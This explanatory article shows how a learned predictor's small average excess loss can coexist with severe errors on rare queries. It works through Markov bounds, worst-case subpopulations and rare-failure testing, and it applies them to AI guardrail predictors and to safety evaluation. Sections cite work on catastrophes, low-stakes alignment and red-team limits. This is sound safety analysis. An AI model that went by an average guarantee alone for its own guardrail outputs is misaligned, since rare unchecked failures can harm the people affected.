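# Average excess loss and per-query error guarantees for learned predictors

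## Queries, predictors and excess loss

A learned predictor is a model, usually a neural network, that takes a question and returns a probability for the answer. Its developers nearly always measure its average quality over many questions, but the people who use it often care about one. Suppose an AI agent at a water utility proposes to reschedule some valves overnight. Before approving the change, the operator asks a separate predictor how likely the change is to harm anyone, and the predictor returns 0.05. On a hundred thousand similar test questions, the predictor's probabilities were on average almost as good as any could be. The operator needs this particular answer to be right, but the predictor may be badly wrong on a few questions without much effect on its average.

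### The error on one query

A query is a question put to a predictor, together with its context. If an operator asks "Will this harm anyone?" about two different valve schedules, those are two different queries. The query distribution gives the probability of each query, and it can differ between training, testing and real use.

Log loss scores a prediction once the true answer is known. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to that answer, measured in nats. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 nats for 0.5 and 3.00 nats for 0.05.

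Part of this loss is nobody's fault. A perfect forecaster of a fair coin still pays 0.69 nats a toss. To separate the avoidable part from the rest, one compares the predictor with a reference predictor, an ideal that gives the best available probability on every query. For a yes-or-no query x, write r(x) for the reference probability of "yes" and q(x) for the predictor's. If "yes" really does come up with probability r(x), the predictor's expected loss is −r ln q − (1 − r) ln(1 − q), and the reference's own expected loss is the same expression with r in place of q. The difference is the pointwise excess loss:

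e(x) = r ln(r/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference to the prediction. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) derives the same identity for distributions over any set of outcomes. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) identifies the subtracted term, the reference's own loss, as the Shannon entropy of the outcome.

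The pointwise excess loss e(x) is never negative. Since ln z is at most z − 1 for every positive z, −e(x) is at most (q − r) + ((1 − q) − (1 − r)), which is zero. The excess loss is zero only when q = r, so log loss is a strictly proper score, meaning that a predictor minimises its expected loss on a query only by reporting the reference probability.

In the valve example, suppose the reference probability of harm is 0.5 and the predictor returns 0.05. The excess loss is then e(x) = 0.5 ln(10) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) ≈ 1.15 − 0.32 = 0.83 nats. It grows without limit as the prediction approaches zero. At 0.005 it is 1.96 nats, and each further factor of ten adds a little over 1.1. Excess loss is also asymmetric. If the predictor returns 0.5 where the reference is 0.05, the excess loss is only 0.49 nats, so in this example underestimating the probability of harm is penalised more than overestimating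 it.

The excess loss on a single outcome can differ greatly from its expectation, e(x). If harm occurs, the predictor's loss is 3.00 nats and the reference's is 0.69, a gap of 2.30. If no harm occurs, which happens half the time, the predictor's loss is 0.05 and the reference's is still 0.69, so the predictor does better than the ideal answer by 0.64 nats. Only the expectation over both outcomes, 0.83, has to be non-negative. In practice, most queries with their full context arise once and have one outcome, which isn't enough to determine e(x).

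The average excess loss, written ε, is easier to estimate than the excess loss on a single query. It is the mean of e(x), the KL divergence for each query, over the query distribution. A predictor that makes the 0.83-nat mistake on one query in a thousand and answers every other query perfectly has an ε of 0.00083 nats. On the hundred thousand test questions, that means about a hundred dangerous reassurances despite the low average. Even ε has to be inferred, because a test set gives the average total loss, which is ε plus the average entropy. A developer who measures 0.30 nats cannot tell from that figure alone whether 0.29 of it was unavoidable.

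### True probabilities or the posterior

The reference can be either the true conditional probability or the Bayesian posterior. The true conditional probability is the rate at which harm actually follows in situations that match the query. The Bayesian posterior averages the predictions of hypotheses about the world, weighting each hypothesis by its prior probability and by how well it explains the data. The posterior is the best that a reasoner with that prior and those data could do, but it can be wrong.

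The choice matters a great deal for LawZero's proposed Scientist AI Predictor, a model that takes a statement and a context and estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. The Predictor would not act in the world itself. Surrounding software would use it as a guardrail to estimate the probability that a candidate action or answer will cause harm, and would withhold the action or answer if that probability is too high.

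In the valve example, if the data contain no hint of a corroded pipe, the posterior probability of harm may be 0.05 while the true probability is 0.5. A predictor that returns 0.05 then has zero excess loss against the posterior and 0.83 nats against the truth. Conversely, if the evidence is thin, the posterior may be 0.5 even though the change is certain to be harmless. An output of 0.05 is then overconfident given the evidence but close to the truth by luck, so its excess loss is 0.83 nats against the posterior and only 0.05 nats against the truth.

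Bengio and colleagues deliberately measure error against the posterior, because more computation brings a predictor closer to it on a fixed dataset, which makes the remaining gap an optimisation problem. They leave open whether the dataset contains enough information to identify the relevant hazards from the posterior. For the operator, a small error against the posterior means that the predictor makes good use of the available data, but it may still miss a corroded pipe that was never in the records. This error is also harder to check than error against the true probabilities. A record of outcomes provides evidence about the true probabilities, but the exact posterior is generally intractable and so unavailable for comparison.

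Statistical learning theory often compares a predictor with the best one in some fixed family. Mey (2020), in *A Note on High-Probability Versus In-Expectation Guarantees of Generalization Bounds*, defines excess risk this way, as a predictor's average loss minus that of the best member of the family. This difference cannot be negative on average, but it can be negative on a particular query, even in expectation, because the member that is best overall may be poor at that query. (Mey also uses "point-wise excess loss" for the gap on a single observed outcome, the quantity calculated above as −0.64.) e(x) is guaranteed to be non-negative on every query only if the reference is ideal on every query.

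### Four kinds of guarantee

What could a developer promise the operator? The possible promises differ in how close they come to the one answer at stake.

| Guarantee | Statement | What the operator learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | The mean of e(x) over the query distribution is at most ε | The predictor is good overall |
| Share of queries | At most a fraction δ of queries have e(x) of t or more | Bad answers are rare |
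| Query class | The mean of e(x) over a named class, such as questions about water safety, is at most a stated level | The predictor is good at questions like this one |
| Single query | e(x) is at most t for this x | This answer is close to the reference |

The guarantees are ordered by how useful they are to someone with a single question. This is not a strict order of logical strength, because Markov's inequality turns any average guarantee into a guarantee on the share of queries with large error. But a single-query guarantee that covers every possible query does imply all the others.

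Zhou, Casares and colleagues, in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, describe six imaginary self-driving systems that all have an average performance of 62.5%. One system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so a passenger who knows the road and the weather can tell when to trust the car. In two of the six, the failures follow no simple pattern in those features. All six would satisfy the same average guarantee, but only some allow a useful guarantee for a class of journeys. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, other things equal, the more predictable system is preferable, which seems right for the operator's purposes.

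A typical theorem bounds excess risk "with probability at least 1 − δ", where, as Mey explains, the probability is over the draw of the training sample. The phrase can be misread as a guarantee about a share of queries. When δ is small, the developer probably drew a sample for which the bound holds, but the bound still applies only to an average over queries.

Training yields an average guarantee because it minimizes average loss. Each step computes the mean loss over a batch of examples and shifts the network's parameters to lower it, so a query counts in proportion to how often it appears. All queries share the same parameters, so a step that improves ten common queries slightly and damages one rare query can still lower the mean. Log loss also doesn't depend on the stakes, so a mistaken probability of 0.05 adds the same loss whether the question is about rain or poison. The average and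 per-query guarantees coincide only when ε is exactly zero. Excess loss on a query cannot be negative, so a zero average forces it to zero on every query that has positive probability. Bengio and colleagues similarly require their training objective to reach zero at the posterior and nowhere else. Real training stops above zero, and ε alone does not determine which queries have the remaining error.

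### Catastrophes and low stakes

An average-case guarantee limits a predictor's mean error, while a worst-case guarantee limits its error on every input. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) gave an early explanation of why this difference matters for AI safety. It defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Christiano argued that traditional machine learning typically has no reliable way to avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions.

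Christiano proposed letting the learner consult an oracle during training, perhaps a human reviewer, that labels any sequence of observations and actions as catastrophic or not, including sequences that never occurred. During real operation there is no time to consult it, and one catastrophe counts as failure. With unlimited access to the oracle, the problem becomes easy in principle. One could search all possible environments for one in which the agent causes a catastrophe, add that case to the training data with a penalty, and repeat until no such environment is found. A competent learner would need a manageable number of repeats, but the search takes exponential time. Christiano therefore suggested replacing it with a second model that searches for failures, a form of adversarial training, but said he did not think this would work on its own.

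The framework also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A reader commented on the post that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle judges by outcomes alone and the environment can do anything computable, then some environment produces the bad outcome regardless of the agent's choices. The oracle would have to judge the decision itself, and Christiano does ask it to flag only cases where the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on plausible observations.

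In a later post, *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano argues that an average guarantee is enough when no small number of decisions matters much. Let ρ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, k the delay (counted in decisions) before the system can retrain on new data, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is a total shortfall, compared with an aligned model, of at most a constant times ρk√T. The shortfall per decision then shrinks like 1/√T, so a system that keeps learning from its mistakes does nearly as well as an aligned model in the long run. The proof needs conditions that neural networks do not meet, and for them Christiano offers a heuristic argument. The bound is informative only while ρk is small compared with everything at stake. If one valve schedule can poison a town, ρ is so large that the bound does not rule out the poisoning.

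Christiano left the handling of catastrophes as the other half of the alignment problem. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* approaches it differently, by trying to estimate how often a network would behave catastrophically without first finding an input that makes it do so. If such inputs are rare enough, even billions of samples may contain none, so the hope is to use the network's internal structure instead. For example, if a catastrophe required twenty internal features to be active at once, each independently active on one input in a hundred, the estimate would be 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low to measure by testing. In experiments so far, these methods have not beaten importance sampling, the standard technique of drawing rare cases more often and then correcting for it. Success would amount to a guarantee on the share of bad answers with an extremely small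 δ, but only for the input distribution used in the estimate.

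## What a small average says about the share of badly answered queries

A developer who knows only that a predictor's average excess loss is small can still limit the share of queries that it answers badly. The tool is Markov's inequality, a short result from probability theory. Choose a threshold t, and let the failure set contain every query whose excess loss e(x) is at least t. For a query x drawn from the query distribution,

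P(e(x) ≥ t) ≤ ε/t

To prove this, compare e(x) with a function that equals t on the failure set and 0 everywhere else. On the failure set, e(x) is at least t. Elsewhere it is at least 0, because excess loss is never negative. So e(x) is at least as large as the other function on every query, and its average, ε, is at least the other function's average, which is t times the mass of the failure set. Dividing by t shows that the mass of the failure set is at most ε/t.

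Suppose ε is 0.01 nats and t is 0.5. Then at most 0.01/0.5 = 2% of queries have an excess loss of 0.5 nats or more. A predictor has an excess loss of 0.5 nats if it gives 0.05 as the probability of harm when the reference probability is about 0.38. The bound falls slowly as the threshold rises. It is 1.2% at 0.83 nats, the error in the valve example, and still 0.2% at 5 nats. At a threshold of 0.01 nats, the bound is 100% and therefore vacuous.

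Operators read probabilities, so it helps to convert excess loss into error in probability. Pinsker's inequality implies that the excess loss e(x) is at least 2(r − q)², where r is the reference probability and q the predictor's. An answer that is off by 0.5 therefore has an excess loss of at least 0.5 nats. If the average excess loss is 0.01 nats, at most 2% of answers can be that far off. The limit is 12.5% for answers off by 0.2 or more and 50% for answers off by 0.1 or more, and it is possible for about half of all answers to be off by 0.1.

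The 2% also applies to each query separately. If an operator asks 50 independent queries, the chance that at least one falls in the failure set can be as high as 64%. The failure set could also include every question about a rare subject, if those questions make up no more than 2% of all queries. Bengio and colleagues rely on a guarantee of this general type when they assume that the Scientist AI Predictor's answers approach the posterior on all but a shrinking share of deployment queries.

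### What the bound depends on

The proof relies on e(x) never being negative. If it could be negative, gains on some queries could offset large errors on others. Suppose a developer compares the predictor with an older model instead of an ideal reference, and the predictor is worse by 1 nat on half the queries and better by 0.98 nats on the other half. The average difference is 0.01 nats, but the difference exceeds the 0.5 threshold on half the queries.

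The developer also needs to know ε. A measured total loss of 0.30 nats shows only that ε is at most 0.30, so up to 60% of queries could fail at the 0.5 threshold. To lower that bound to 2%, the developer has to show that 0.29 of the 0.30 nats is entropy.

Some theorems in learning theory leave a similar gap because they bound a predictor's excess risk only on average over possible training samples. Mey uses Markov's inequality to convert such a bound into one that holds for most samples. If the average over samples is 0.01 nats, then at least 95% of samples produce a predictor with ε of at most 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 nats. Applying the inequality again, this time over queries, limits the failure share of those predictors to 40%. Both steps are valid, but using the inequality twice makes the final bound much looser.

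Finally, the queries in use have to come from the distribution that ε describes. If the failures all concern night-time schedules and the operator asks only about those, every answer can be bad. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general point for safety tests of AI models that all the harm may lie in a region that is almost never sampled in tests but accounts for almost all real use. A clean test result then puts no limit on harm in use unless a further assumption links the two distributions.

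### Why the average alone gives no better bound

No bound smaller than Markov's follows from the premises above alone. Suppose a predictor matches the reference exactly on 98% of queries and has an excess loss of exactly 0.5 nats on the other 2%. Its average excess loss is 0.01 nats, and the share of queries it fails on, 2%, equals Markov's bound. The same construction works for any threshold t above ε. A predictor with an excess loss of exactly t on a fraction ε/t of queries and zero elsewhere has an average of t × ε/t = ε, and its failure share equals the bound. Such a predictor exists for every t under log loss, because the excess loss on a query grows continuously from zero, without limit, as the prediction moves away from the reference.

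Keeping a predictor's probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 doesn't change the 2%. This restriction caps the excess loss on any query at 6.9 nats, but the construction uses an excess loss of only 0.5 nats.

An average excess loss of 0.01 nats can come from an excess of 0.5 nats on 2% of queries or 5 nats on 0.2%, with none on the rest. If the loss per query has no cap and there are a hundred thousand equally likely queries, it can even come from an excess of 1,000 nats on a single query. As Rao notes in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), a limit on the average error does not limit the worst case.

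*The Weakest Link* (2026) applies this arithmetic to a student model that learns to imitate a teacher model's chain of reasoning. If training keeps the student's average deviation from the teacher below d per step over T steps, the student can still deviate by almost T × d on one step by copying the teacher perfectly on all the others. The possible error on a single step therefore grows with the length of the chain. To reduce this problem, the paper applies the limit to every initial stretch of the chain as well as to the whole. This mostly helps with early steps. The tenth step can now deviate by at most 10d, but the last step can still deviate by almost T × d if all the others are perfect.

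### Two predictors with the same losses and different failures

Even the full distribution of losses does not identify which queries are answered badly. Let A and B be disjoint sets of queries, each with probability 2%. One predictor has an excess loss of 0.5 nats on every query in A and zero elsewhere. A second has the same excess loss on every query in B and zero elsewhere. Both have an excess loss of 0.5 nats with probability 2% and zero with probability 98%, so they have the same average, variance and share of failures at every threshold. Their expected total loss is also the same, since the entropy part depends only on the reference. But an operator with a query in A gets a bad answer from the first predictor and a perfect answer from the second.

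The construction extends to the whole set of queries. We can divide the queries into 50 sets of 2% each and construct 50 predictors that each fail on a different set. All 50 have the same loss distribution, and exactly one of them fails on any given query. A developer who knows only the loss distribution can't tell which predictor is in use, so they can't rule out failure on any query.

Real models show a milder version of this. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) studies Rashomon sets, which are groups of models that have similar accuracy on a task but make different predictions for individual cases. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examines the problem in medical diagnosis, where two equally accurate models can give the same patient different diagnoses because their training started from different random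 seeds. The paper also points out that a higher error rate leaves more room for disagreement. Markov's inequality gives a similar limit here. If two predictors each fail on at most 2% of queries, then the queries on which either one fails make up at most 4% of the total.

If two predictors give very different probabilities for the same query, at least one of them must be far from the reference. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are close to it, because they may have the same fault. Haghighat and colleagues reduce disagreement by correcting outliers, patching local biases with validation data and reconciling pairs of models that differ around a test point. Their methods kept accuracy competitive across several datasets. The reconciled model gives an operator a less arbitrary answer, though it may still be wrong.

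### What more knowledge buys

A developer who knows more about the excess loss than its average can often lower the 2% figure. The table gives four invented cases, all with an average excess loss of 0.01 nats.

| What else the developer knows | Bound on the share with e(x) ≥ t | At t = 0.5 | At t = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | ε/t | 2% | 0.5% |
| The standard deviation σ is 0.03 | σ²/(σ² + (t − ε)²) | 0.37% | 0.023% |
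| The average of e(x)⁴ is 0.00002 | 0.00002/t⁴ | 0.032% | 0.0001% |
| The average of exp(20e(x)) is at most 2 | 2 exp(−20t) | 0.009% | below 10⁻¹⁵% |

The second row uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount. It helps only when the standard deviation is small. For the predictor that loses 0.5 nats on 2% of queries, the standard deviation is 0.07 and the formula gives exactly 2% again. If the standard deviation were larger, Markov's inequality would give a tighter bound.

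The last two rows apply Markov's inequality to a function of the loss rather than to the loss itself. Mey gives the general form, in which the share is at most the average of φ(e(x)) divided by φ(t) for any increasing, non-negative function φ. (Mey's version concerns variation between training samples, but the mathematics is the same.) Functions that flatten out, such as a square root, give no improvement if we know only the average loss. Functions that curve upwards can give a large improvement, but their averages don't follow from ε, so they need separate evidence.

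The gain is largest for very rare failures. Suppose a developer wants a threshold that at most one query in a million exceeds. With ε = 0.01, Markov's inequality gives a threshold of 10,000 nats, which is too large to be useful. The exponential condition in the last row gives 0.73 nats.

This evidence is hard to obtain. Losses on single outcomes vary even for a perfect predictor, so the spread of measured losses is not the spread of e(x). Higher moments also depend heavily on a few very large values. If a test set misses them, the estimate is too low and the bound looks much better than it should. How quickly the tail falls off in trained networks has to be measured. Even knowing this exactly would not show where the failures are, because the 50 predictors above would have identical entries in every row.

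### Estimating the share from tests

Any test average has sampling error. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a hundred thousand independent tests estimate the mean to within about 0.003 nats at 95% confidence. Developers who estimate ε at 0.01 should then allow for 0.013, even if they know the entropy exactly. That raises the limit on the failure share from 2% to 2.6%.

When each test has a clear verdict, a more direct method is to count failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p and n independent tests all pass. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. At the same confidence, 149 tests without a failure show that the failure rate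 is below 2%, so a fairly small test does as well as Markov's inequality with an average excess loss of 0.01 nats.

Rare failures take far more tests to detect. Kaur gives the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts designed to elicit harmful output. If a model produces no harmful output on the set, the upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%. A model with a true harm rate of one in a thousand would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, or about 30,000 if the harm rate is one in ten thousand.

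These figures assume that the test prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain families of prompts written from the same template. A model that answers one prompt in a family well will probably answer the rest well too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones and the upper limit rises to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

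What counts as one test also matters. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. However, Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures.

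Medical researchers also use the rule of three for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, but warns that a trial with no adverse events does not show that a drug has none. It also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for them. Detecting failures is a serious problem for excess loss, because a tester must know that e(x) is below t to pass a query, and a single outcome does not show this. The rule therefore works best for failures that a tester can recognise, such as a harmful response, and less well for errors such as predicting a probability of 0.05 when it should have been 0.38. A tester can use a low failure rate to bound expected harm only by also knowing how bad a failure can be, as *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes about tests of AI agents.

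### Coverage in language models

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov-type argument to study the log loss of language models. The query is a prompt, the outcome is a complete response, and the reference is the distribution that produced the training data. The paper defines the coverage profile Cov_N as the probability that a response drawn from the reference is at least N times as likely under the reference as under the model. Despite the name, a lower value is better, because Cov_N measures how often the model gives such a response far too little probability. In the valve example, an outcome of harm counts toward Cov_N at N = 10, because its probability is 0.5 under the reference and 0.05 under the predictor.

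Chen and colleagues prove that, for N above 1,

Cov_N ≤ KL/(ln N − 1 + 1/N)

where KL is the average excess loss over whole responses. If KL is 0.01 nats and N is 10, the limit is 0.71%.

The denominator is smaller than ln N because the model can assign some responses a higher probability than the reference does. Let z be the reference probability of a response divided by the model's. For those responses ln z is negative, so Markov's inequality doesn't apply to ln z. It does apply to ln z − 1 + 1/z, which is never negative. The average of this quantity over responses from the reference is at most KL, because 1/z averages at most 1. Whenever z is at least N, the quantity is at least ln N − 1 + 1/N, and Markov's inequality then gives the bound. Chen and colleagues also construct a pair of distributions that nearly reaches the bound, so the general bound can't be improved much.

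This share matters for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from a model and keeps the best one. The method works poorly if good responses are too improbable to turn up in N attempts. The bound implies that a low enough KL ensures good coverage. But KL is measured over whole responses and usually grows with their length, so the bound can become vacuous for long responses.

The average excess loss can be large even when the share of badly answered queries is small. Suppose an event is so rare that it never occurs in n training examples. A model that fits the observed frequencies gives it a probability of zero, so the average excess loss is infinite and Markov's inequality gives no useful bound on the share. But the model does badly only when that event occurs. Chen and colleagues show that, with probability 1 − δ over the training data, the share is at most of order ln(1/δ)/n. For δ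 = 0.05 the logarithm is 3.0, which is the 3 in the rule of three.

Their main theorem extends this beyond the simple example. If the model family contains the true data distribution and training finds the best fit to the data, coverage can improve faster than average loss as the data grow, without an explicit penalty for longer responses. They tested this on models that had to find paths through graphs, about 5% of which followed a rule too difficult for the models to learn from the available data. KL rose in proportion to path length, while the share of badly covered responses stayed about the same.

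In another of their experiments, KL fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, the version of the model with the lowest KL did worse in best-of-N sampling than one selected by a procedure that targeted coverage. A developer who watches only the average could therefore keep training past the point where the share of bad answers was lowest. This is difficult to check directly because, as Chen and colleagues note, neither KL nor coverage can generally be estimated without knowing the reference probabilities. A developer can estimate both for a student model trained to imitate a teacher network, because the teacher's probabilities are available.

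## Query classes too rare for the average to protect

An average guarantee also limits how badly a predictor can do on a whole class of queries, such as every question about contaminated water. Let p be the mass of the class, meaning the probability that a random query belongs to it. The average excess loss ε is the sum of a contribution from inside the class and one from outside. The inside contribution is p times the mean excess loss of the class. The outside contribution is at least zero, because excess loss is never negative. Therefore

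mean of e(x) over the class ≤ ε/p

If ε is 0.01 nats and the class makes up 10% of queries, its mean excess loss is at most 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 nats. For a class of 1%, the limit is 1 nat, more than the 0.83 nats in the valve example. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses the same division for prediction sets, which are ranges of answers meant to contain the truth.

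### When the bound becomes vacuous

Suppose the developer clips the predictor's outputs to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the excess loss on any query at ln(1000), or about 6.9 nats. The bound ε/p adds no constraint beyond this cap once p falls to ε/6.9, which is 0.145% of queries for ε = 0.01. A predictor can answer every query in a class that small as badly as clipping allows, match the reference everywhere else, and still have an average excess loss of no more than 0.01 nats.

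If the reference probability is 0.5 throughout the class, the largest possible excess loss is only 2.76 nats, and the bound is vacuous when the class makes up 0.36% of queries or less. Without clipping, the loss has no maximum, so the bound is never strictly vacuous, but a bound of 100 nats is no more useful to an operator than a vacuous one.

The table gives the limit on a class's mean excess loss, in nats, with clipping at 0.001 and 0.999.

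| ε | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | One in a million | Vacuous below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous | 1.45% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | vacuous | vacuous | vacuous | 0.145% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | vacuous | vacuous | 0.0145% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | vacuous | 0.00145% |

Some of the queries that matter most are this rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% contain signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT writes replies instead of returning probabilities, but a predictor that received the same mix of queries could give the worst possible answer to all three classes and still keep its average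 excess loss within an ε of 0.01.

The mass of a rare class is also hard to measure. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A test that is right 99% of the time would flag about a hundred healthy people for every sick one. A developer who counts these false alarms as members of the class will overestimate p and calculate an ε/p limit that is too low.

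The guarantee for the Scientist AI Predictor has a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues define a failure of "epistemic caution" as an answer that is confident where the posterior is not. At a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails if it returns less than 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1, and likewise near 1. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, the Predictor may be overconfident on some rare queries. Even if only 0.01% of queries fail, the failures could include every query in a class that makes up 0.01% of the total. Bounding the average excess loss by ε = 0.01 nats gives a far weaker limit on its own, because the mildest failure at this tolerance has an excess loss of about 0.021 nats, so Markov's inequality allows up to 48% of queries to fail.

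### The worst class of a given size

A developer may not know which class to worry about. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) therefore study the worst mean loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction p of the population. For excess loss, this is the mean of e(x) over the p-fraction of queries where e(x) is largest. With a hundred thousand equally likely queries and p = 0.1%, it is the mean over the 100 worst queries. In finance, this tail average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

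To see why no class of mass p or more can do worse, pick any cut-off c. On every query, e(x) is at most c plus the amount by which e(x) exceeds c, counted as zero if it doesn't. That amount is never negative, so the ε/p argument applies to it as well:

mean of e(x) over the class ≤ c + (1/p) × mean over all queries of max(e(x) − c, 0)

If c is the cut-off that separates the worst p-fraction from the rest, the right-hand side equals the mean of the worst p-fraction. That fraction is itself a class of mass p, so the limit is attained. (If several queries tie at the cut-off, the class may have to include only part of one. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that the upper limit holds anyway.)

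Setting c to zero gives the bound ε/p again. CVaR equals ε/p whenever all the excess loss falls on a class of mass p or less. A developer who knows only ε can't exclude this case, so ε/p is the best bound available from the average alone, up to the cap of 6.9 nats. Knowing the mean excess loss on the worst queries can give a much tighter bound. If that mean is 1.5 nats for the worst 0.1% of queries, no class of that size or larger can have a higher mean, whereas ε/p is 10 nats.

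Li and colleagues also reverse the calculation, setting a maximum acceptable loss and looking for the smallest class size at which even the worst class meets it. In one of their examples, a model predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors differed markedly between combinations of age and race in ways that neither attribute showed alone, so a list of groups made in advance could easily have missed the worst one.

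The tail has to consist of expected losses, because losses on single outcomes also reflect chance. Suppose an event happens on 5% of queries, and a predictor correctly gives it a probability of 0.05 on every query. The predictor's excess loss is zero everywhere, but the worst 5% of its observed losses average 3.00 nats. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) identifies the tail of expected losses, rather than observed losses, as the measure of the worst-served subpopulation. Li and colleagues estimate expected losses by training a second model to predict the loss from chosen attributes, and then correct for that model's errors. Their result therefore covers only classes that those attributes can describe.

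Estimating a tail average also takes more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* shows that, in the worst case, estimating the average over the worst fraction p of queries takes about 1/p times as many tests as estimating an ordinary mean to the same precision. For the worst 0.1% of queries, that is about a thousand times as many.

### How many classes can fail at once

Although the average can't protect a particular rare class, it does limit how many can fail. Suppose m classes have no queries in common, and each has a mass of at least p and a mean excess loss of at least t. Together they contribute at least m × p × t to ε, so

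m ≤ ε/(pt)

With ε = 0.01, t = 0.5 and p = 0.01%, at most 200 classes can fail. The full set of queries divides into 10,000 disjoint classes of that size, so at least 98% of them stay below the threshold. If each failing class has the maximum loss of 6.9 nats, at most 14 can fail.

This is reassuring about a class picked at random, but safety classes are not a random sample. The cap doesn't protect a developer with a list of ten, each making up 0.01% of queries, because all ten could fail completely and add only 0.007 nats to the average excess loss. They might well fail together if their failures have a common cause, such as sparse training data. The cap also requires disjoint classes, and safety classes can overlap. One bad answer about lead in a school's water supply could count against classes about water, children and poisons.

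The average also limits the number of bad answers. In N uses, the expected number with an excess loss of t or more is at most Nε/t, even if the queries are related, because expectations still add. With the same ε and t, a million queries produce at most 20,000 bad answers in expectation. ChatGPT was receiving over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that volume, the limit would be 50 million bad answers a day. A class that makes up one in a million queries would come up 2,500 times a day, and the predictor could get every one of those wrong without approaching the limit.

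Ordinary testing would probably miss such a class. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the chance that a class making up a small fraction p of queries is absent from m tests but appears at least once in N uses, which is about e^(−mp) × (1 − e^(−Np)). If one query in a million belongs to the class, the chance is about 90% for a hundred thousand tests and ten million uses.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to extrapolate from the tests instead. For each test query, they estimate the probability that a model produces a harmful output, and they fit a curve to the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method is useful when the worst queries in deployment are more extreme versions of those in the tests, but much less useful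 for a separate kind of failure that doesn't appear in the tests.

### Frequency against stakes

The expected harm from a class of queries is its frequency multiplied by the harm per failure, so a rare class matters less unless its failures are severe. Suppose 2% of a predictor's answers are bad and each costs a water utility £100 in wasted work, or £2 per query on average. If the predictor also gets every query wrong in a class of one in a million, and each of those failures costs £2 million, that class adds another £2 per query. The rare class is a larger problem than ordinary errors only if each failure costs more than £2 million, but poisoning a town would cost far more than that.

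The objection holds in the setting of Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment*, where retraining corrects errors before the losses add up, but not for a query class in which the first failure is irreversible. Christiano also warns that a situation can be unsafe even when each decision is low-stakes, because it could deteriorate through thousands of small steps that humans don't understand.

The rare class is the reason a guardrail needs a predictor. If one proposal in a million is certain to cause harm and the rest are certainly harmless, a guardrail that returns 0.001 for every proposal has an average excess loss of only about 0.001 nats, but it never detects a harmful one. Almost all of its excess loss comes from the harmless proposals, for which 0.001 is slightly too high.

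OpenAI assesses rare classes of query separately from average traffic, by testing its models on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental-health conversations. In October 2025 it reported that an update to GPT-5 had raised compliance with its guidelines on these conversations from 27% to 92%. The same improvement in real conversations about psychosis and mania would have raised the compliance rate over all messages by less than 0.01 percentage points.

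The best method for estimating the probability of a rare failure also depends on the stakes. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in small language models. The paper's own method, which had less bias, usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they would be for a catastrophic failure.

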